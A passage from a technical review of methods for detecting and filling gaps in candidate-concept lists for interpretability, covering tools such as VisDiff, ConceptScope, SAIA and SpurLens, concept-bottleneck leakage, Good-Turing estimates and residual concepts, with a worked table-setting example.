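| GPT-4V, from a grid of pictures | CLIP | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, from a grid of pictures | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.43 |
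| BLIP-2, from the difference between average embeddings | CLIP | 0.12 | 0.23 |

On the easy pairs, VisDiff's best-of-five score was 0.99. Dunlap and colleagues describe the 0.80 as the share of differences that the tool identified, but this is uncertain because partial matches earn half marks. A score of 0.80 could come from 80% full matches and no partial ones, or from 60% full matches and 40% partial ones.

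The most useful part of the experiment is that it separates suggestion from ranking. The rows with GPT-4 and captions use the same method of suggestion, but their best-of-five scores range from 0.61 to 0.80 depending on the ranker. So a poor ranker left many correct differences on the full list but below the top five. To someone who reads only those five, this looks the same as a failure to suggest the differences at all. CLIP was the best ranker here, partly because it gives graded scores while the others answer yes or no.

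The tool also worked fairly well on mixed sets. When the researchers swapped 30% of the pictures between the two hard sets, the score for the top suggestion fell from 0.63 to 0.49. This suggests that the tool may still be useful when some labels are wrong.

However, GPT-4 wrote most of the planted differences, suggested the answers and graded them. A difference that GPT-4 rarely thinks of was unlikely to get into the test, so the scores probably overstate coverage for labels that people make. Dunlap and colleagues had people check the planted descriptions, and the checkers judged 96% correct, but this does not show which differences were missing. The test left out differences in position, size and image quality. It left out position partly because a web search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns a cat on the right.

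Their list of failures also includes spatial differences, such as "a plant to the left of the couch", which CLIP often ranked low. In another case, the captions given to GPT-4 described cupcakes too generally to distinguish buttercream from fondant. When the sets showed birds and aeroplanes in flight, CLIP ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more general description of birds. This mistake matters for hypothesis enumeration because a label that means all birds would get a hypothesis that excludes most of them.

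### What captions leave out

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) measured how often captions preserve a known attribute. A language model predicted from each picture's caption whether the attribute was present. The comparison method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of CLIP's patch vectors as a combination of a few learned features. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attribute | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | Sparse features from CLIP |
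|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Captions often used a general word, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. But the comparison favours the sparse features, because Choi and Lim used labelled training pictures to choose the best feature and threshold for each attribute, while the captions had no such tuning. The results are good evidence that captions omit attributes, but they exaggerate how much better an unsupervised search of CLIP's features would do.

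A caption that leaves out an attribute matters less when a tool reads many captions. If each caption has an independent 30% chance of mentioning the attribute, the chance that none of 20 captions mentions it is $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. With a 5% chance per caption, it is 36%, and if the captioning model always writes "pattern" instead of naming the specific attribute, it is 100%. This may be why VisDiff did well with BLIP-2, whose captions averaged only 41 characters. LLaVA-1.5's captions were almost ten times as long, but VisDiff's best-of-five score on the hard pairs was 0.70 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.80 with BLIP-2.

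ConceptScope, the tool built on the sparse features, looks for features that are unusually strong in one class but not needed to recognise it. It doesn't depend on captions or on a classifier's mistakes. Choi and Lim tested it on known correlations between classes and other attributes by checking how many of the ten pictures it retrieved for each attribute had that attribute. On Waterbirds it scored 100%, as did two other recent tools, and Domino scored 90%. On NICO++, a harder collection, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74% and Domino 24%. Choi and Lim acknowledge that ConceptScope can find only what CLIP encodes, and cite its weaker results on textures and emotions as an example.

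### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

Newer tools can revise their lists. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet tools for generating and editing pictures and running them through an image model. The agent, SAIA, suggests an attribute that the image model might rely on, tests it, and writes a conclusion. It then generates new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts again using what it has found. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

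Researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted preferences. One such model might recognise vases but give a lower score to any vase that isn't ceramic. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better over successive rounds, and better than the best of ten descriptions from separate agents that could not revise their conclusions. Learning from failed hypotheses therefore seems to help more than making more independent attempts.

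Ten further models depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required both, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, but in only 20% when either was enough. These figures are rough because there were only five models of each kind. The agent probably stops once it finds one attribute that works. BC-LLM's prompt has a similar weakness, since it forbids unions of two concepts.

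SAIA also did worse on preferences that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector's preference for men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations narrow its hypotheses and make it look for confirmation. This is plausible, but they also note that the picture generator is less reliable for rare concepts, so poor test pictures may have caused some correct hypotheses to fail.

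The way the answers were planted limits what the test can show about blind spots. For every attribute except age and gender, the researchers used SigLIP to determine whether a picture had the attribute, by comparing the picture with a phrase such as "a red bus". This works well for colours, materials and backgrounds. If they had tried to plant "the cup is left of the plate", SigLIP's results would probably have been close to random, and the model would not have had the intended preference. A benchmark that uses a dual encoder to plant its answers will therefore tend to omit the concepts that dual encoders represent worst.

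### Filters that reject correct candidates

Many tools shorten the list of candidates before testing any of them. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for cues that lead multimodal language models to report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of pictures with unusual settings. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, up to 32 in the main experiments. An object detector then finds the pictures in which each cue is most and least visible, and the tool compares the tested model's answers on the two sets.

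Several rules remove candidates before that comparison. The request to GPT-4 covers only objects and background elements, so GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest a camera angle or a drawing style. GPT-4 then rejects anything the detector might have trouble finding, and Hosseini and colleagues give "sunlight" as an example. In the tank story, the classifier had learned brightness, so this filter would probably remove the best explanation even if GPT-4 had suggested it.

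Another rule removes any candidate that shares a word with the object's name. It's meant to prevent trivial suggestions, but for pictures of horses with a caption printed in the corner, it would also remove "the word horse".

These rules suit the tool's stated purpose, which is to find some strong cues reliably, not all of them. People agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present in 93% of sampled COCO pictures and 90% of ImageNet pictures. Such high agreement would hardly be possible for sunlight. But the rules are a serious drawback for listing hypotheses, because a filter that always rejects a certain kind of concept leaves it out even if GPT-4 readily names such concepts.

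VisDiff's prompt narrows the list in a different way. GPT-4 must write its suggestions as captions, limit each to one concept, and avoid the phrase "more of". These rules suit CLIP, which is best at scoring short captions. But if two sets of images both show crowds and differ only in crowd size, GPT-4 would have to express the difference another way. The prompt's examples also replace a list of particular insects with "insects", which favours broad concepts over the narrower ones that a label may have meant.

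Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions with those of other language models, including Gemini, and found substantial overlap. They take this as a sign that their results don't depend on the choice of model. The overlap could equally mean that the models leave out the same things, and the experiment can't rule this out because it used no planted cues.

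## Experiments on noticing and filling gaps in the list

Outside a benchmark, there is no planted answer to check a list of candidate concepts against, so researchers can detect a missing concept only indirectly. The listed concepts may predict the labels badly, people's answers may fit none of them, or the proposer may keep coming up with new ones.

### When the listed concepts predict worse than the features

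Suppose a head trained on all of an encoder's features gets 90% of new pictures right, while a classifier that receives only scores for the listed concepts gets 70%. The features then seem to contain something useful that the list lacks. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this comparison into a completeness score,

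$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

where $A_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the full model, $A_{\text{concepts}}$ the best accuracy that the concept scores allow, and $A_{\text{random}}$ the accuracy of guessing. If guessing is right half the time, the example has a score of $20/40=0.5$.

A list can contain most of the right concepts and still score 0. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, the label depends on whether an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no features is present. A list of nine of these features scores 0 because someone who knows all nine can still only guess the label.

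A perfect score can also hide a gap, because the score compares the list with the model and not with what the labels mean. *Measuring What Matters* provides a task that could show this, using computer-generated robots whose type depends on their body parts. At low resolution, neither people nor machines can see the robots' knees. If the type depended on the knees, a classifier without the knee concept would do no worse than one with access to every pixel. Fully ambiguous labels cause the same problem, since a list with "bright day" but not "tank" would score 1 on the tank pictures.

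A classifier can score low even when the list of concepts is complete. In another task from the same benchmark, the concepts are the 27 rules that a valid Sudoku board must meet, one for each row, column and block, so the list is complete by construction. But if detectors make independent mistakes on 1% of the rules, the classifier will reject $1-0.99^{27}$, or 24%, of the valid boards. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that an incomplete list and a final classifier of the wrong form have much the same symptoms.

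A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary neural network because its list lacks concepts or because it detects the listed concepts badly, and the two causes are easy to confuse. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with deliberately shortened lists, including one with 22 of the usual 112 concepts for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A bottleneck model with yes-or-no concepts identified 47.9% of the birds, and an ordinary neural network identified 64.8%. A linear classifier given the correct values of the same 22 concepts reached 84.9%, so mistakes in detecting those concepts could account for the whole gap, even though 90 concepts were missing. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, the correct values of nine concepts gave only 76.2% accuracy, while the ordinary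 network reached 92.5%, so that list did leave out useful information.

### Scores that leak the label

Many bottleneck models pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a yes or no. If "curved beak" scores 0.93 for one species and 0.88 for another, the final classifier can tell the species apart, although the answer is yes for both. This is called leakage. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task if

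$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y),$$

that is, if the model's score $\hat C$ contains more information about the label $Y$ than the true value $C$ does. Leakage makes an incomplete list look complete.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the effect with concepts unrelated to the label, which was whether a number was odd or even. A model given the true values of these concepts could only guess the label, but the soft scores contained much more information about it. Random concepts also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a similar model with uninformative concepts was highly accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers rounded its scores to yes or no.

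Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings or terms from Roman law as concepts. This worked because of the same linear algebra that made random strings work for Gare and colleagues. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear layer so that the final classifier cannot undo the bottleneck. This may not be enough when one encoder supplies both the image features and the concept scores, because the new layer can then learn a linear map. Tapli and colleagues also measure how selectively a set of concepts responds to the pictures. This can show that a list is irrelevant, but not that a relevant list is missing an entry.

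Comparing soft scores with rounded ones can also fail as a test for leakage. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify bird species from different versions of the 112 concepts.

| What the classifier receives | Soft scores | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts as a person annotated them for each picture | – | 37.5% |
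| Scores from an encoder that uses the whole picture | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Scores from an encoder limited to small patches | 42.8% | 46.0% |

Rounding made no difference to the encoder that used the whole picture, because researchers usually give all pictures of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are hidden. An encoder can then recognise the species and output its standard labels, which identify the species even when each one is a plain yes or no. These labels match the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. A single crowd worker annotated each picture, so 37.5% is a rough guide and not a ceiling.

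A stricter test is to hide the evidence for a concept and see how far the model's score for that concept falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In one widely used type of model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. This test requires someone to know where the evidence for a concept should be.

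*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by comparing how well predicted and true concept values predict the label. If the predicted values do better, they leak extra information about the label. People have to supply the true values, which is feasible for a short list but a lot of work for thousands of candidates. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalizing the information in concept scores during training reduces leakage even when many concepts are missing, which should make gaps in the list easier to see.

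### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A completeness score needs an unrestricted model for comparison. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for a sign of trouble in people's behaviour instead. Their robot arm learns how to carry a cup from people who move the arm themselves. It has a list of features $\Phi$ that a person might care about: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives these features different weights, and people are assumed to prefer movements with a low weighted cost:

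$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}}.$$

With $\beta=0$, the person moves the arm at random, and with a very large $\beta$, they move it almost perfectly. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, which forced the robot to treat every movement as evidence for one of its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer $\beta$ and $\theta$ together. If only low values of $\beta$ are plausible under every hypothesis, the person's movements seem random by every standard the robot has, and the list probably lacks what the person cares about. The weight vector always has length 1, because larger weights could otherwise make up for a low $\beta$.

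Twelve people demonstrated each task. The robot identified the right hypothesis with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations of keeping the cup away from the laptop. The list did not include keeping the cup away from the person's own body, and when people demonstrated that task, the robot spread its belief over all hypotheses and settled on the lowest values of $\beta$.

The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a listed one. From a different starting position, some movements away from the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The method also raised a false alarm when people were asked to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, although the best movement by the robot's measure was to lower it immediately, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained even though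 the right feature was on the list. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved this.

For corrections during a movement, the robot compares a person's push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features equally:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ the weight given to effort. A hard push to straighten a tilted cup may lower it slightly, but that would be a wasteful way to lower a cup, so $\hat\beta$ is small and the robot mostly ignores the push.

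In a study with 12 people, this robot came significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed $\beta$ when the corrections concerned something outside its list ($p=0.001$). The difference was not significant when they concerned a listed feature. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with this robot, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain doesn't learn what the person meant by it.

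The same idea works for labels. If a candidate agrees with a share $a$ of the labels, then $\beta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. If the best candidate agrees with only 55% of the labels, $\beta=0.2$, which is a clear sign of a gap. As with any check of fit, a close lookalike of the intended concept would pass.

### How often the next candidate will be new

A proposer that still produces new concepts after many requests can probably produce more. If it is asked for one candidate 200 times and 12 concepts come up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next candidate will be new is $12/200$, or 6%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing, according to *Besting Good--Turing* (2025).

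A modern justification is short. If a concept has probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent draws, it comes up exactly once with probability $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$. With $f_1$ for the number of concepts seen once,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{N}=\sum p(1-p)^{N-1}\;\approx\;\sum p(1-p)^{N},$$

and the sum on the right is the chance that draw $N+1$ produces a concept missing from the first $N$. The two sums differ by at most $1/N$.

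How accurate is the 6%? *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

$$\frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

For 200 draws and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error bound is 36 percentage points, which is useless here. Reducing it to five points takes about 10,000 draws. But the guarantee covers every possible distribution, and the typical error is much smaller. A count of 12 usually varies by three or four between runs, which changes the estimate by about two points.

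The 6% is a probability, not a number of missing concepts. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If $f_2$ concepts came up exactly twice, at least about

$$\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

concepts remain unseen. With $f_1=12$ and $f_2=5$, this gives 11. Spangher and colleagues applied the method to short instructions that improve a language model's prompt, which they collected from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts that another program had optimised. They stress that the estimate covers what their sampling has not yet drawn, not what no sampling could ever find.

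That limitation is decisive for hypothesis enumeration. Suppose a proposer names 20 concepts with a probability of 5% each and never names the intended one. After 200 draws, the expected number of concepts seen exactly once is 0.007, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. A proposer with a narrow range appears to have listed everything sooner than one with a wide range. Rewordings make a list look less complete, because "smokes" and "is a smoker" count as two concepts unless someone merges them.

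Another experiment by Spangher and colleagues suggests which concepts language models may never name. One model labelled texts according to a concept, a second read the labelled texts and wrote down the rule it inferred, and the first applied that rule to new texts. This amounts to listing what a label might mean, but with only one guess and a known answer. Across about 1,200 concepts, the models conveyed local patterns best, such as a joke that ends with a surprise. Even larger models seemed unlikely to convey concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with, so most were not simply vague. However, the forecast for larger models extrapolates a trend, and the first model may have applied some concepts badly.

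### Residual concepts and candidates from images

The simplest way to fill a gap is to let the data suggest what is missing. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with scores $Wf$ for named concepts, where $f$ is CLIP's image vector, and add a few vectors $U$ without names:

$$\hat y=\Psi_c(Wf)+\Psi_r(Uf).$$

The classifier $\Psi_c$ is first trained using the named concepts. Then $U$ and $\Psi_r$ are trained on its errors. Finally, the program pulls each new vector towards the closest phrases in a bank of candidates until the vector has a readable name. For example, "nectar" helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" helped separate hawthorn fruit from peaches.

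Marcou and colleagues also add residual variables, 20 in most experiments, but leave them unnamed. This table compares both methods with models that are not restricted to concepts.

| Pictures | Named concepts only | With added concepts | Unrestricted model | Names for the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | Yes |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% | Yes |
| Birds, general concept list | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% | Yes |
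| Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% | No |
| Animals, 9 of 85 concepts | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% | No |

Residual concepts help when a concept is readable in the features but nobody proposed it. Until they are named, they can also use directions that text matching cannot read, but naming them by the nearest phrase brings back the limits of text matching. Shang and colleagues take the names from a bank of nouns and adjectives, so a residual vector for "left of" would get the name of something else. They had the least success with birds, for which they suspect common concepts are too coarse.

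Unnamed variables (residuals) raise accuracy without showing which concepts were missing from the list, and they can also make the listed concepts irrelevant to the predictions. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 residuals with ordinary training, correcting the named concepts hardly changed the predictions. To fix this, they train the model on corrected concepts. When someone corrects a concept, they also update the residuals, using the correlations between concepts and residuals.

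Residual methods, like the tools that look for error slices, need errors to learn from. On the tank pictures, "bright day" would already predict the labels, so there would be no errors left for $U$ to fit.

Gare and colleagues drew candidate concepts from the images, a method that does not depend on mistakes. It also addresses concepts that are readable but were not proposed, especially accidental ones like the weather. Tapli and colleagues caution that such methods tend to miss context and relations, partly because some of them rely on detecting objects.

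### A second encoder

A concept missing from the features can only come from other features, preferably those of an encoder trained differently. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, which learns from captions, and DINO, which doesn't, on the same pictures with the same architecture. The two were about equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP's features responded more to object categories and written text, and DINO's more to colours and styles. This difference must come from the training method. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a system that combines the two because of this difference.

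For the tank pictures, DINO's features should make differences in brightness easier to find. They may also help with some entangled concepts, such as an object and its printed name. But DINO has no text encoder, so its candidates are unnamed heads. DINOv2 also did no better than CLIP in the binding tests by Huang and colleagues, and most encoders in *Discarded or Unreachable?* lost the distinction between left and right in pooling. For relations, reading the patch vectors is therefore more likely to work than adding a second summary vector.

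*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) instead trains CLIP's image encoder further, using a signal from an image generator. On the nine kinds of visual difference that Tong and colleagues identified, the average score of a large OpenAI model rose from 19.2% to 33.3%. Two-thirds of the pairs still fail, and one of the nine scores did not change.

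### Questions about chosen pictures

People know what their labels mean, so asking them about a few more pictures can reveal the intended meaning even when the list omits it. The difficulty is choosing which pictures to ask about. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) requested labels for the examples a model was least certain about. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels this way, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The chosen examples often had unusual backgrounds or belonged to rare product categories, which distinguish one possible meaning of a label from another.

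One example shows why this works. The labelled pictures are red squares (yes) and blue circles (no). Suppose a head adds 1 for red and 1 for square, and subtracts 1 for blue and 1 for circle. Red squares then score 2 and blue circles score −2. A blue square scores 0, so the program requests a label for it, and the answer shows whether "yes" means red or square.

If the features don't record shape, red squares score 1, while blue circles and blue squares both score −1. The head's confidence is the same for both blue shapes, so uncertainty doesn't lead the program to ask about blue squares. Tamkin and colleagues found that the attributes that settle the meaning are much easier to separate linearly in the features of pretrained models, which fits this explanation. Questions chosen by uncertainty can therefore find a concept that nobody proposed or that text matching cannot detect. They are less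 reliable for entangled concepts and cannot be expected to find concepts absent from the features.

The usual saving in labels may also be smaller than fivefold. *Plex* (2022) reports that large pretrained image models needed 20% to 30% fewer labels when the program chose pictures whose two most likely classes were nearly tied than when it chose them at random.

Random questions are less efficient, but they don't depend on the features. If 2% of the pictures would expose the missing concept, 150 random questions will include at least one such picture about 95% of the time.

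### A table setting that passes every test

Suppose labellers mark photographs of laid tables, and the label means that the fork is to the left of the plate. Of 200 pictures from restaurants, all with white tablecloths, 196 have the fork on the left. Of 200 from homes, all with bare wooden tables, 196 have it on the right. A language model reads a caption for each picture, and none of the captions mentions the side. It proposes "white tablecloth", "restaurant" and "wine glass". The encoder does not record left and right in its summary vector. These would be plausible results:

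| Test or remedy | Result | Why the gap stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 98% accuracy from the list and from all the features, so a score of 1 | Neither contains the fork's side |
| Fit to the labels | "White tablecloth" agrees with 392 of 400 | Eight mismatches look like labelling mistakes |
| Good-Turing estimate | One concept seen once in 200 draws, or 0.5% | The proposer never mentions the side |
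| Residual concepts | No gain in accuracy | The features have nothing to add |
| Second encoder | No gain in accuracy | Its summary vector lacks the side too |
| 20 questions about the least certain pictures | All answers fit "white tablecloth" | The program picks cream or half-covered tables, where the fork's side still follows the type of room |

Leakage doesn't explain the high accuracy here, since "white tablecloth" predicts 98% of the labels even as a plain yes or no.

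Someone who looked at the eight mismatches together might notice the forks. Mirroring the pictures could also reveal their role. Nobody would need to suspect the forks first if mirroring were one of a standard set of edits, along with cropping and changing the colours. If the labellers saw ten mirrored restaurant pictures with the fork now on the right, they would answer no to all ten, although every tablecloth was still white.
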